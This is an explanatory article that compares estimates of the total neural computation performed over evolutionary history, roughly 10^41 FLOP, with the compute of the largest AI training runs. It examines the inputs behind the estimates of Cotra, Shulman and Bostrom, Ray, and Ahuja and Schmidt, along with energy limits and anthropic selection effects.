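# How Evolution's Computation Compares with the Training Compute of Capable AI Models

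## The two processes compared and the units used

Natural selection and the training of artificial neural networks are the two processes that have produced systems able to hold a conversation or prove a theorem. Natural selection took less than a billion years to get from the first neurons to the human brain, while engineers train a large AI model in months. Researchers have tried to express the work of each process as a number of arithmetic operations, and the two numbers differ greatly.

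The usual figure for evolution is about 10^41 operations, a rough total for the activity of every animal nervous system that has ever existed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed it in 2020 in a study of when AI might transform the world. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 operations, which rounds to 10^27. The ratio between the two totals, called the compute gap, is therefore about 10^14, or a hundred trillion. Yet AI models match or beat people at many tasks. Either the engineers' method of search needs vastly less computation than evolution did to produce brains, or the two totals do not count the same thing, or both are partly true.

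Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so the gap is fourteen orders of magnitude. The operation being counted is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures its speed, much as miles measure distance and miles per hour measure speed. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, runs at roughly 4×10^17 FLOP/s. It would need about 80 years to perform 10^27 FLOP and more than half a million times the age of the universe to perform 10^41 FLOP.

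Confusing computing speed (FLOP/s) with total computation (FLOP) leads to large errors. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) imagine a computer that replays a billion years of evolution in one year, which would require a speed of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The total is about 3×10^7 times larger, because a year has about that many seconds. Reading their range as a total therefore understates the computation by more than seven orders of magnitude, half the size of the compute gap.

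### Selection and gradient descent as searches

In natural selection, genomes vary from parent to offspring through copying errors and the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, and some of these differences alter the offspring's nervous system. The number of offspring an animal leaves is something like a score, though nobody assigns it. Heritable differences that help animals leave more offspring become more common in the next generation, and the cycle repeats. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) described the process as trying large numbers of possibilities, selecting the best and combining successes from different lines.

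Evolution selects only for reproductive success, so intelligence counts only through its effect on the number of offspring, and it can reduce that number. Shulman and Bostrom point out that cleverer animals may use more energy and mature more slowly, and that where life is very dangerous, an animal may die before the benefits of its capacity to learn outweigh these disadvantages.

Gradient descent, the method behind today's large AI models, starts from an artificial neural network: a long calculation whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters. In a language model the calculation takes a stretch of text and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training usually starts with random parameters. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and measures the error, which for a language model is large when the network gave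 a low probability to the word that actually came next. It then works out, for every parameter, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. Finally it moves all the parameters together by a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new value = old value − step size × slope

The full list of slopes is called the gradient, which gives the method its name. The method varies a single set of parameters rather than a population. It uses the error on the examples as the score and replaces the old set with the adjusted one at each step.

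Backpropagation finds every slope in one backward pass through the calculation, which takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the original run. The alternative is to change one parameter slightly, run the network again and measure how the error changes. For a network with a hundred billion parameters, that would take a hundred billion extra runs for a single step.

A toy network with two parameters shows how training adjusts them. The network multiplies its input, 2, by the first parameter, 3, to get 6, then multiplies that by the second parameter, 0.5, to output 3. The right answer is 5, so the output is off by 2, and the error (the square of the miss) is 4. Training calculates the slopes backwards from the output. At this point the error falls at a rate of 4 per unit of increase in the output, a slope of −4. The output rises by 6 for each unit added to the second parameter, so the slope for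 that parameter is −4 × 6 = −24. The output rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the intermediate value, which rises by 2 for each unit added to the first parameter, so the slope for the first parameter is −4 × 0.5 × 2 = −4. With a step size of 0.01, the parameters become 3.04 and 0.74, the output rises to about 4.5, and the error drops to about 0.25.

The backward sweep saves computation by reusing results. It used the −4 at the output for both parameters, and in a deep network it uses each layer's results for all the layers before it. Natural selection has no backward sweep. Differences in reproduction reflect the combined effect of a whole genome in a particular life, so selection is a gradient-free search, which uses only the variants' scores.

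### From nerve impulses to FLOP/s

A training run consists of floating-point operations, but an animal performs none, so the figure for evolution estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to stand in for all those nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom explain that this matters because an evolutionary search on a computer needs a supply of variants and a way of scoring them, and the scoring usually takes most of the computing. Scoring for intelligence plausibly means simulating how each brain develops, learns and thinks. The 10^41 figure in effect counts the operations needed to simulate the animals' lives and adds nothing for selection. Shulman and Bostrom also allow that a decent test of an animal's competence might take far fewer operations than simulating its whole life.

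To convert nerve activity into FLOP/s, most researchers start from the human brain. Carlsmith (2020) made the most thorough attempt, an investigation for Open Philanthropy that drew on more than 30 experts and is summarized in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which cross from cell to cell at junctions called synapses. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival. One FLOP covers the simplest models of a spike's effect on the receiving cell, and the higher figure leaves room for complications. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

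Carlsmith also budgets 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which across 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, though several models of learning plausibly fit within the same range. Carlsmith adds little for the brain's other signals, such as diffusing chemicals and local electric fields, mostly because they are slower, less spatially precise or rarer than spikes, or less clearly relevant to what the brain can do.

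Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Other methods do little to narrow this wide range. One method estimates the computation needed to model the retina and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec's old estimate for the retina, which covers only the detection of edges and motion, gives a whole-brain figure of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

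The longer version of the study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), lists earlier estimates that multiply synapses by firing rates. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that the approach is right, since they all share it. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a better guide to the state of knowledge. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

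The 10^15 figure is an amount of computation that would probably be enough to match the brain, though a better design than the brain's might need much less. It covers only running a finished brain, and producing one takes a different amount. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

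Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s among 10^11 neurons gives about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. If the true figure were a hundred times higher or lower, any evolutionary total based on this conversion would shift by two orders of magnitude. That shift is large by most standards but small compared with the gap of fourteen orders of magnitude between the two processes.

### Whether intelligence can come from search without understanding

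Much of the interest in the comparison comes from an argument about whether people must understand intelligence before they can build it. In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of runaway machine intelligence by 2045. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress, because the further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised the knowledge they need and the more elaborate their theories become. Their main example was the brain, where evolution has shaped each circuit separately, whereas a computer chip repeats the same few elements billions of times. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

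Slowing progress in neuroscience delays AI only if AI depends on understanding cognition. In the extracts on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves state that it does, because nobody can create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides the possibilities into understanding the brain, duplicating it and building something equivalent from scratch. The slowdown would also delay duplication, because a scan of a brain is no use without a model of how its parts behave, and Allen argued that it would delay building from scratch too. AI Impacts objects that the evidence is all qualitative, and that slow progress and a long way to go do not show that researchers will miss a particular date.

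A more basic reply, in print before Allen and Greaves wrote, is that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Moravec argued in the 1970s that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly hard, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. He also argued that search need not be hopeless, because although the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of parts, searching in stages avoids most of them. For a device with thirty parts and ten candidates for each, testing every combination takes 10^30 trials. Building it in ten stages of three parts, and keeping the best version at each stage, takes about 10,000 trials, plus some overhead for planning. The product will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, and the method works only where a half-finished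 device is already useful.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more formally in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence without "any antecedent intelligence or forethought", so people, who have both, should in principle be able to do it much faster. Chalmers agreed with Allen more than this suggests, and thought that finding the right algorithms was the main obstacle to AI and hardware a lesser one. He also listed possible objections, such as that evolution needed an enormously complex history that nobody could reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck.

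Even if evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, Allen's argument could still hold if such a search takes too much computation. If it needs something like 10^41 FLOP, engineers cannot run one and will have to understand intelligence in order to build it, with the slower progress Allen expected. If 10^27 FLOP is enough, they can skip much of the science that Allen thought indispensable. Gradient descent looks like the less demanding kind of search, since nobody has to know how the finished network works in order to train it. But people designed the networks and wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so it is debatable how far training counts as search without understanding. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom judged that rerunning evolution in a straightforward way would remain infeasible even after another century of growth in computing power at the historical rate.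 Feasibility therefore depended on how much computation a more efficient search could save, and they could not tell whether that would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

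## Estimates from counting animals and neurons

The two best-known estimates of evolution's computation both multiply three quantities:

total FLOP = neurons alive at one time × FLOP/s per neuron × seconds of evolution

Researchers can't count the neurons that existed in the past, so they count the animals alive today, assume that earlier populations were about as large, and choose how much arithmetic to treat as equivalent to one neuron. The arithmetic per neuron is by far the least certain of the three.

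### Insects over a billion years

Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, which make up most of the animal biomass on land. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom give every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to cover all other animals, from copepods (tiny marine crustaceans) to birds and mammals, and reach 10^25. Humans add very little to this total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, or less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

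The compute needed to simulate one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Multicompartment models, which divide the cell into segments and calculate each one separately, take three or four orders of magnitude more, or about 10^10 FLOP/s. A model that describes whole groups of neurons together could take two or three orders of magnitude less than the very simple model, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

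To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, Shulman and Bostrom's imagined computer has to run a billion times faster than life. With the most detailed neurons, the required speed is:

10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s

This agrees with the top of their published range, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but the bottom does not follow from their inputs. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, the lowest figure they describe, the same multiplication gives 10^34, a thousand times more than they print. Reaching 10^31 would require a thousandth of a FLOP/s per neuron, or one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they applied the reduction from the group models twice, which would account for the missing factor.

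Multiplying the range by the 3×10^7 seconds in a year and correcting its low end gives a total of 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 FLOP. The total is 3×10^44 FLOP with the simple neuron model, which takes 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and about 4×10^47 FLOP with the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

Shulman and Bostrom themselves later treat the published speed as a total, describing it as "the number of neural computations" in our evolutionary past. Comparing 10^31 with a training run of 10^27 FLOP gives a gap of four orders of magnitude, but the estimate's inputs imply a gap of more than fourteen.

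### Worms since the first nervous systems

The figure of 10^41 comes from Cotra (2020). *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra considered six hypotheses based on biology. One of them, the evolution anchor, is that training would take about as much computation as all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. She gave it a probability of about 10%.

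Cotra dates the first nervous systems to around the time animals split from other organisms with complex cells, because nearly all animals have neurons. An online database of such dates puts the split about 600 million years ago. That is about 2×10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

For the population she uses nematodes, a group of mostly tiny roundworms that includes *C. elegans*. Her source is a web page, Tomasik's *How Many Wild Animals Are There?*, which puts the number of nematodes alive at between 10^20 and 10^22. Cotra takes the middle of that range and assumes that each worm's nervous system performs 10,000 FLOP/s. The whole calculation is then:

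10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The figure of 10,000 FLOP/s seems to come from the roughly 7,500 synapses of *C. elegans*, at a little over one FLOP/s each. Carlsmith's central figure for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, implies 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse, so the two conversions roughly agree. All the worms together perform 10^25 FLOP/s. At that rate, a training run of 10^27 FLOP corresponds to less than two minutes of evolution.

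Nematodes dominate the total for evolutionary history, although humans now nearly match them. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7×10^24 FLOP/s. The 10^7 people whom Shulman and Bostrom assume for the time before agriculture come to only 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' share, and for nearly all of the 600 million years there were no people at all. Cotra thinks the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same throughout. She therefore uses the nematode as the "average ancestor", although the sum covers every animal alive at the time and most of those animals have no human descendants.

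Cotra spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any of her other hypotheses, and expected that more research could easily improve the inputs. She acknowledges that her estimate leaves out whatever did the work of neurons before true neurons existed. It also leaves out DNA, although in an animal with very few neurons, simulating gene activity might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Including either would raise the total. But she also expected engineers to need less computation than evolution did, for instance by using smaller populations, which would lower her estimate for training an AI. She made no correction in either direction and called this "an easy fudge".

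The starting date is a choice. Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems, in the organisation of the genome.

### Which inputs move the total

The two estimates are easier to compare in the same units. If each of Cotra's 10^21 animals has 302 neurons, like *C. elegans*, there are 3×10^23 neurons in total, each performing about 33 FLOP/s.

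| Input | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra | Difference in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10^25 | 3×10^23 | 1.5 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1 to 10^10 | 33 | −1.5 to 8.5 |
| Seconds of evolution | 3×10^16 | 10^16 | 0.5 |
| Total FLOP | 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 | 10^41 | 0.5 to 10.5 |

Shulman and Bostrom's low-end total nearly matches Cotra's, but only because two differences cancel. They assume about thirty times as many neurons, and their lowest figure for computation per neuron is about a thirtieth of hers. With Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, their total is 6.6 orders of magnitude above hers. Computation per neuron accounts for 4.6 of those, the number of neurons for 1.5 and the length of time for 0.5.

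Much of the disagreement about how much computation a neuron requires arises because the estimates measure different things. A Hodgkin–Huxley simulation reproduces a cell's electrical behaviour, including details that may not matter to the animal. Carlsmith asked how much arithmetic would be enough to do what a brain does, and Cotra's figure for the worm is in line with his answer. There is good reason to prefer the lower estimates when measuring how much useful computation animals performed. The higher ones are relevant to anyone who doubts that a simplified neuron would learn and behave like a real one.

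Tomasik calls his animal counts amateur estimates, but field data have since come close to them. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, report that 4.4×10^20 nematodes live in the world's surface soils, a little under half of Cotra's figure. Their estimate is based on more than 6,700 soil samples, which van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2020) describe in *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition*. Median densities range from 44 worms per 100 grams of dry soil in hot deserts to 2,695 in tundra. The samples cover only the top 15 centimetres of soil, so worms living deeper or on the sea floor would add to the total.

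The insect count needs more correction. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and estimated that the soil holds about 10^19 arthropods (insects, spiders, mites and their relatives), give or take a factor of two. That matches the number that Shulman and Bostrom took from a 1952 source. But more than 95% of these animals are mites and springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects), which have far fewer neurons than a fruit fly's 100,000.

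Ray (2018), in *How many neurons are there?*, used more realistic brain sizes. Ray treated most soil arthropods as springtails with about 5,800 neurons each, and the remaining few per cent as fruit flies. Tomasik had guessed the springtail figure by scaling down from a fruit fly. This gives 6×10^22 to 2×10^23 neurons in land arthropods, at least five times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of 10^24. Ray estimates that all animals together have 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, shared about equally among small land arthropods, nematodes and fish. Birds, mammals and humans each contribute less than 1% of the total. Ray's totals differ by a factor of a few between parts of the page, but even the highest is well below 10^25.

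Ray also tried to allow for changes in animal life over time, which the other two estimates do not. Ray's high estimate assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals over the past 540 million years. It comes to 7×10^32 neuron-years, where a neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. The low estimate multiplies the lower figure for neurons alive today by the 470 million years since insects appeared, which gives 10^32. Cotra's inputs also amount to about 10^32 neuron-years, and Shulman and Bostrom's to 10^34. Ray did the work for Paul Christiano, who later advised Cotra on her study, so Ray's and Cotra's estimates are not entirely independent, but Ray used different data.

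The next table starts from Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP and changes one input at a time. The alternatives come from the ranges above.

| Input | Value behind 10^41 | Lower alternative and new total | Higher alternative and new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode-like animals alive at one time | 10^21 | 10^20 gives 10^40 | 10^22 gives 10^42 |
| Neurons alive at one time, all animals | 3×10^23 | 10^23 gives 3×10^40 | 10^25 gives 3×10^42 |
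| FLOP/s per neuron | 33 | 1 gives 3×10^39 | 10^10 gives 3×10^49 |
| Length of time | 10^16 seconds | 470 million years gives 1.5×10^41 | A billion years gives 3×10^41 |

Both alternatives for the length of time raise the total, because Cotra rounded her 600 million years down. The choice of date changes the total by at most a factor of three, and the count of animals can change it by a factor of ten either way. The compute assumed per neuron can raise it by more than eight orders of magnitude, so the total could be too low by much more than it could be too high. Even the lowest total in the table, 3×10^39, is three trillion times the largest known training run, so no single change comes close to closing the compute gap.

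Fish could raise the total a lot without any unusual assumption. A nematode neuron has about 25 synapses and a human neuron has thousands, which is why the estimate is only 33 FLOP/s per neuron for the worm but about 10^4 for the human brain. Ray estimates that vertebrates, nearly all of them fish, have accumulated between 1.5×10^31 and 5×10^31 neuron-years. If a fish neuron needed as much arithmetic as a human one, fish alone would account for 5×10^42 to 2×10^43 FLOP, or 50 to 200 times Cotra's entire total. Fish neurons may well need less. But whether tiny animals dominate the total depends partly on how much arithmetic a neuron in a larger brain represents, so the total could be 10^43 FLOP even if every worm count is correct.

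### The cost of simulating the surroundings

All these totals cover nervous systems and leave out the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that simulating how neurons fire also requires simulating what the animal sees, touches and eats. He gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Training it requires keeping track of the board as well as running the network, just as simulating a worm would require simulating the soil around it.

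The objection matters most to people who treat evolution's total as an upper limit on the compute AI could require. Sempere was one of them. He had found the evolution anchor unusually forceful because he accepts that literally rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. But if simulating the surroundings takes far more compute than simulating the brains, 10^41 FLOP would not be enough for the rerun, and the limit would be higher. An extra 10% would be negligible next to the other errors, as Misha Yagudin remarked to Sempere, but a factor of 10^10 would make the estimate far too low.

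Sempere does not know which it would be. His low-compute example is the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer of about 5×10^11 FLOP/s, and his high-compute example is a planet the size of Earth with a complex atmosphere. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) estimates the compute for both. A computer that ran Minecraft throughout evolutionary history would perform 5×10^27 FLOP. The computer used for one simulation of the global atmosphere would perform 4×10^29 FLOP over the same period, about four trillionths of 10^41.

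Those additions are tiny because they cover only one coarse simulation of a world that all the animals share. A weather simulation does not include the grains of soil around a worm. Giving the surroundings as much computation as the nervous systems, 10^25 FLOP/s, would only double the total. That would be enough to run a separate copy of Minecraft for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. But it would be only 10,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^21 nematodes, which is very little for simulating anything. If every nematode needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would rise to 5×10^48 FLOP. So the computation needed for the surroundings depends mostly on whether it grows with the size of the world or with the number of animals in it.

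Estimates that include more physical detail can be much higher. Ahuja and Schmidt report a calculation by the blogger Meandering Moose, who argues that only a simulation of individual atoms would give a true upper limit. The calculation multiplies ten billion people by 10^28 atoms each, by a million to cover other life and the environment, and by 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^60 FLOP. It assumes one operation per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is probably far too few. They also find the factor of a million arbitrary, and doubt that every atom in every human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

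Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the problem in 2012. They point out that evolution had a physically realistic world without having to simulate it, while AI programs often develop in very abstract surroundings, such as simple games or the symbols of a mathematical proof. They argue that a world designed to reward abstract reasoning could work better than one that also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight, so the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. They also considered using robots in the real world, which would remove the need for a simulated one, but robots operate in real time and might need millions of years to repeat the important steps.

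Simpler worlds are a plausible answer, but they weaken the original argument. Evolution produced intelligence on the real Earth, and nobody has shown that it would do so in a simpler world. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this difficulty when they tried to improve on Sempere's range. They spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that might still give rise to intelligence, and concluded that an estimate based on a smaller world with a smaller population would rest on their guess about what evolution might require, rather than on what it did require. They spent another five hours or so on the computation needed to simulate the Earth's history, and could not work out how it would grow with the number of interactions.

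Ahuja and Schmidt also observe that critics of the evolution anchor tend to confuse two questions: how much computation evolution took, and how much people would need to produce intelligence by a similar process on a computer. Anyone who counts only the work of nervous systems can leave the physical world out of the answer to the first question, because no animal had to calculate the weather or the soil. Cotra's 10^41 is an answer of this kind, and the compute gap of 10^14 depends on it.

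Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating surroundings and bodies, since selection acts on what an animal does with its muscles and senses. It might take many attempts if intelligence evolved on Earth only through unusual luck. But engineers could leave out much of the computation that went toward things other than intelligence. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total, which could be above or below 10^41.

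## Checks from the energy available to life and from luck

The sunlight that reached Earth limits how much computation animals can have done, because every operation in a brain uses energy and nearly all of life's energy comes from sunlight. This limit can be estimated without counting animals, but it covers only Earth. If intelligence arises on very few of the planets that have life, a blind search for it would usually take far more computation than Earth's animals performed.

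### A limit from sunlight

Landauer's principle gives the least energy that an ordinary computation can use. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9×10^−21 joules.

Ahuja and Schmidt build on a calculation by Ege Erdil, who treats the whole Earth as a computer with an energy supply of 4×10^24 joules a year. Over a billion years that comes to 4×10^33 joules, and at the Landauer limit it would pay for:

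4×10^33 joules ÷ 2.9×10^−21 joules per bit = 1.4×10^54 bit erasures

Erdil assumes that each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which makes the ceiling 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP. Counting only the 600 million years since the first nervous systems appeared would lower the ceiling by less than half.

Cotra's 10^41 is at least ten orders of magnitude below this ceiling, but the highest of Shulman and Bostrom's totals, 3×10^51, is close to it. Animals would have needed between 20% and 200% of all Earth's sunlight to perform that much computation, even at perfect efficiency. So they cannot have performed that much, but a very detailed simulation of them could still require it because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a physical process can use more energy than the process itself.

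Erdil then adjusts the ceiling to get a more realistic estimate. He estimates that physical systems fall short of the Landauer limit by four or five orders of magnitude, and he takes off another two or three because most of the sunlight played no part in evolution. This leaves a range of 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP, from which he chooses 10^45. The adjustments are rough guesses, so this figure is much less certain than the ceiling.

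Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter limit that did not depend on a theoretical minimum. They reasoned that a joule used by a human produces more computation than the average joule of sunlight, since much sunlight only warms the air or bounces back into space. Assuming that all sunlight produced computation at the human rate would therefore give a safe upper limit. They calculated this rate in two ways, using either the energy the brain uses or the energy in all the food a person eats.

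With typical values, a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, or 5×10^13 FLOP per joule. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts, so dividing the same computation by the whole body's power gives 10^13 FLOP per joule. The next table multiplies both rates by 4×10^33 joules and compares the results with Ahuja and Schmidt's published upper limits.

| Rate of conversion | FLOP per joule | Total for 4×10^33 joules | Published upper limit |
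|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 5×10^13 | 2×10^47 | 6×10^40 |
| Whole human body | 10^13 | 4×10^46 | 2×10^40 |

The published limits are two to three million times lower than the multiplication gives, and the written report describes no step that explains the gap. Both limits are too low by about the same factor, so the most likely cause is a single input or discount that the two calculations share.

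The published limits are within a factor of five of Cotra's figure, 10^41 FLOP, only because the calculation includes the unexplained factor. Without it, the energy method gives a limit of around 10^47, a million times higher than her estimate. If the published limits were right, Cotra's figure would be too high, because both are upper limits below it. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses, 9×10^37 FLOP from the brain's rate and 2×10^37 from the body's, would make it too high by a factor of a thousand or more.

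The method is also only partly independent of Cotra's. It improves on hers by replacing the count of animals with a measurement of sunlight, but both methods take the brain's FLOP/s from Carlsmith, so any error in that figure affects both results.

Ahuja and Schmidt did the work part-time over two months in a mentorship programme and released it during a "Draft Amnesty Week", with a warning that it might not be fully fact-checked. Their draft gives the whole-body limit as 1.67×10^40 in one place and 1.79×10^40 in another. They also concede that treating sunlight as FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed".

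At the brain's efficiency, Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP would take 2×10^27 joules, or about half a millionth of the sunlight. Even if the average animal's nervous system were a thousand times less efficient than a human brain, one part in two thousand of the sunlight would be enough. Cotra's total is therefore physically possible by a wide margin, but we can't tell from the energy supply whether it is right.

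### Why success on one planet is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom argue that although evolution produced intelligence on Earth with about 10^41 FLOP, we can't infer that a similar search with a similar amount of computation would probably succeed. People could only have found themselves on a planet where the search succeeded, so the evidence from Earth is biased by an observation selection effect.

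Suppose a billion planets have animal life and each uses 10^41 FLOP of neural computation. If intelligence evolves easily and half the planets produce it, there are 500 million civilisations, and a blind search needs two planets on average, or 2×10^41 FLOP. If intelligence is hard to evolve and only one planet in a million produces it, there are 1,000 civilisations, and the search needs a million planets on average, or 10^47 FLOP. Yet in both cases, every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom give a far more extreme example of a hard case, in which intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000.

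Philosophers have not settled whether people should draw any conclusion from their own existence, and the two leading answers disagree. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers who actually exist, or from a narrower class such as members of civilisations. A randomly picked member of a civilisation is certain to come from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should still think so.

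Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. The easy case has 500,000 times as many civilisations, so if civilisations are about the same size, it becomes 500,000 times as likely as the hard case.

A radio lottery in Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, shows why self-indication can seem natural. A station tosses a coin and phones one random number if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should favor tails by about a hundred to one. Supporters of self-indication think that existing is like getting a call. But the people who might have been phoned exist whether or not they get a call, and it is much less clear that there is a pool of possible people waiting to exist.

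The self-indication assumption would strongly support the argument from evolution, but its implications are extreme. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme example, it favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of 10^1000, which would overwhelm almost any biological evidence to the contrary. It also makes people certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they initially gave the idea any chance at all. Even under this assumption, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, since it took billions of years to appear on Earth and nobody has seen any aliens.

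A related dispute concerns the origin of life. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) sets out the standard argument in terms of probabilities. People are certain to observe life on Earth whether life starts easily or not, so observing it doesn't change the probability that life starts easily. Whitmire replies that this confuses evidence people already have with evidence that had to turn out as it did, and that a known fact can still support a theory. The reply has some force when applied to the billion planets, because a planet chosen in advance has a one in two chance of producing a civilisation in the easy case and a one in a million chance in the hard case. But people ask about Earth because they live there, not because they chose it in advance, and this is the source of the bias.

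Self-sampling is the more cautious assumption, but it still allows people to learn from some facts about evolution. For example, observers can exist without echolocation. If it evolves on 1% of planets with observers under one theory and on all of them under another, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second theory relative to the first by 100. Evidence about intelligence must also be something that observers might not have seen.

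### The timing of hard steps

One such fact is when intelligence appeared. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had arrived about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. He saw no reason why evolving intelligence should take about as long as a star takes to burn out. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than that, it should have appeared when the Earth was younger. If it usually takes much longer than a planet has, only lucky planets produce it, and they tend to do so late. Carter thought the second explanation more likely.

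He attributed the difficulty to a small number of hard steps. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as an essential one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". The economist Robin Hanson compared the steps to locks that a burglar must pick by trial and error within an hour. If three of the locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, most burglars fail, but those who succeed have spent roughly 15 to 20 minutes on each. Successful burglars would spend about as long on a lock that takes a million years on average.

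In the simplest version of the model, the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. Among planets that eventually succeed, the share that have done so by a given point is therefore:

(fraction of the habitable period that has passed)^n

By recent estimates, Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years, so humans arrived roughly 80% of the way through its habitable period. If evolution required seven hard steps, 21% (0.8^7) of the planets that completed them would have done so as early as Earth did. With 20 steps the share is about 1%, and with 100 it is one in five billion. If the model is roughly right, evolution on Earth cannot have depended on hundreds of separate, extraordinarily unlikely events.

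In the model, hard steps are also evenly spaced on average, hundreds of millions of years apart, so two are very unlikely to fall within the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. Shulman extends this conclusion to the whole history of primates. One recent hard step is still entirely possible.

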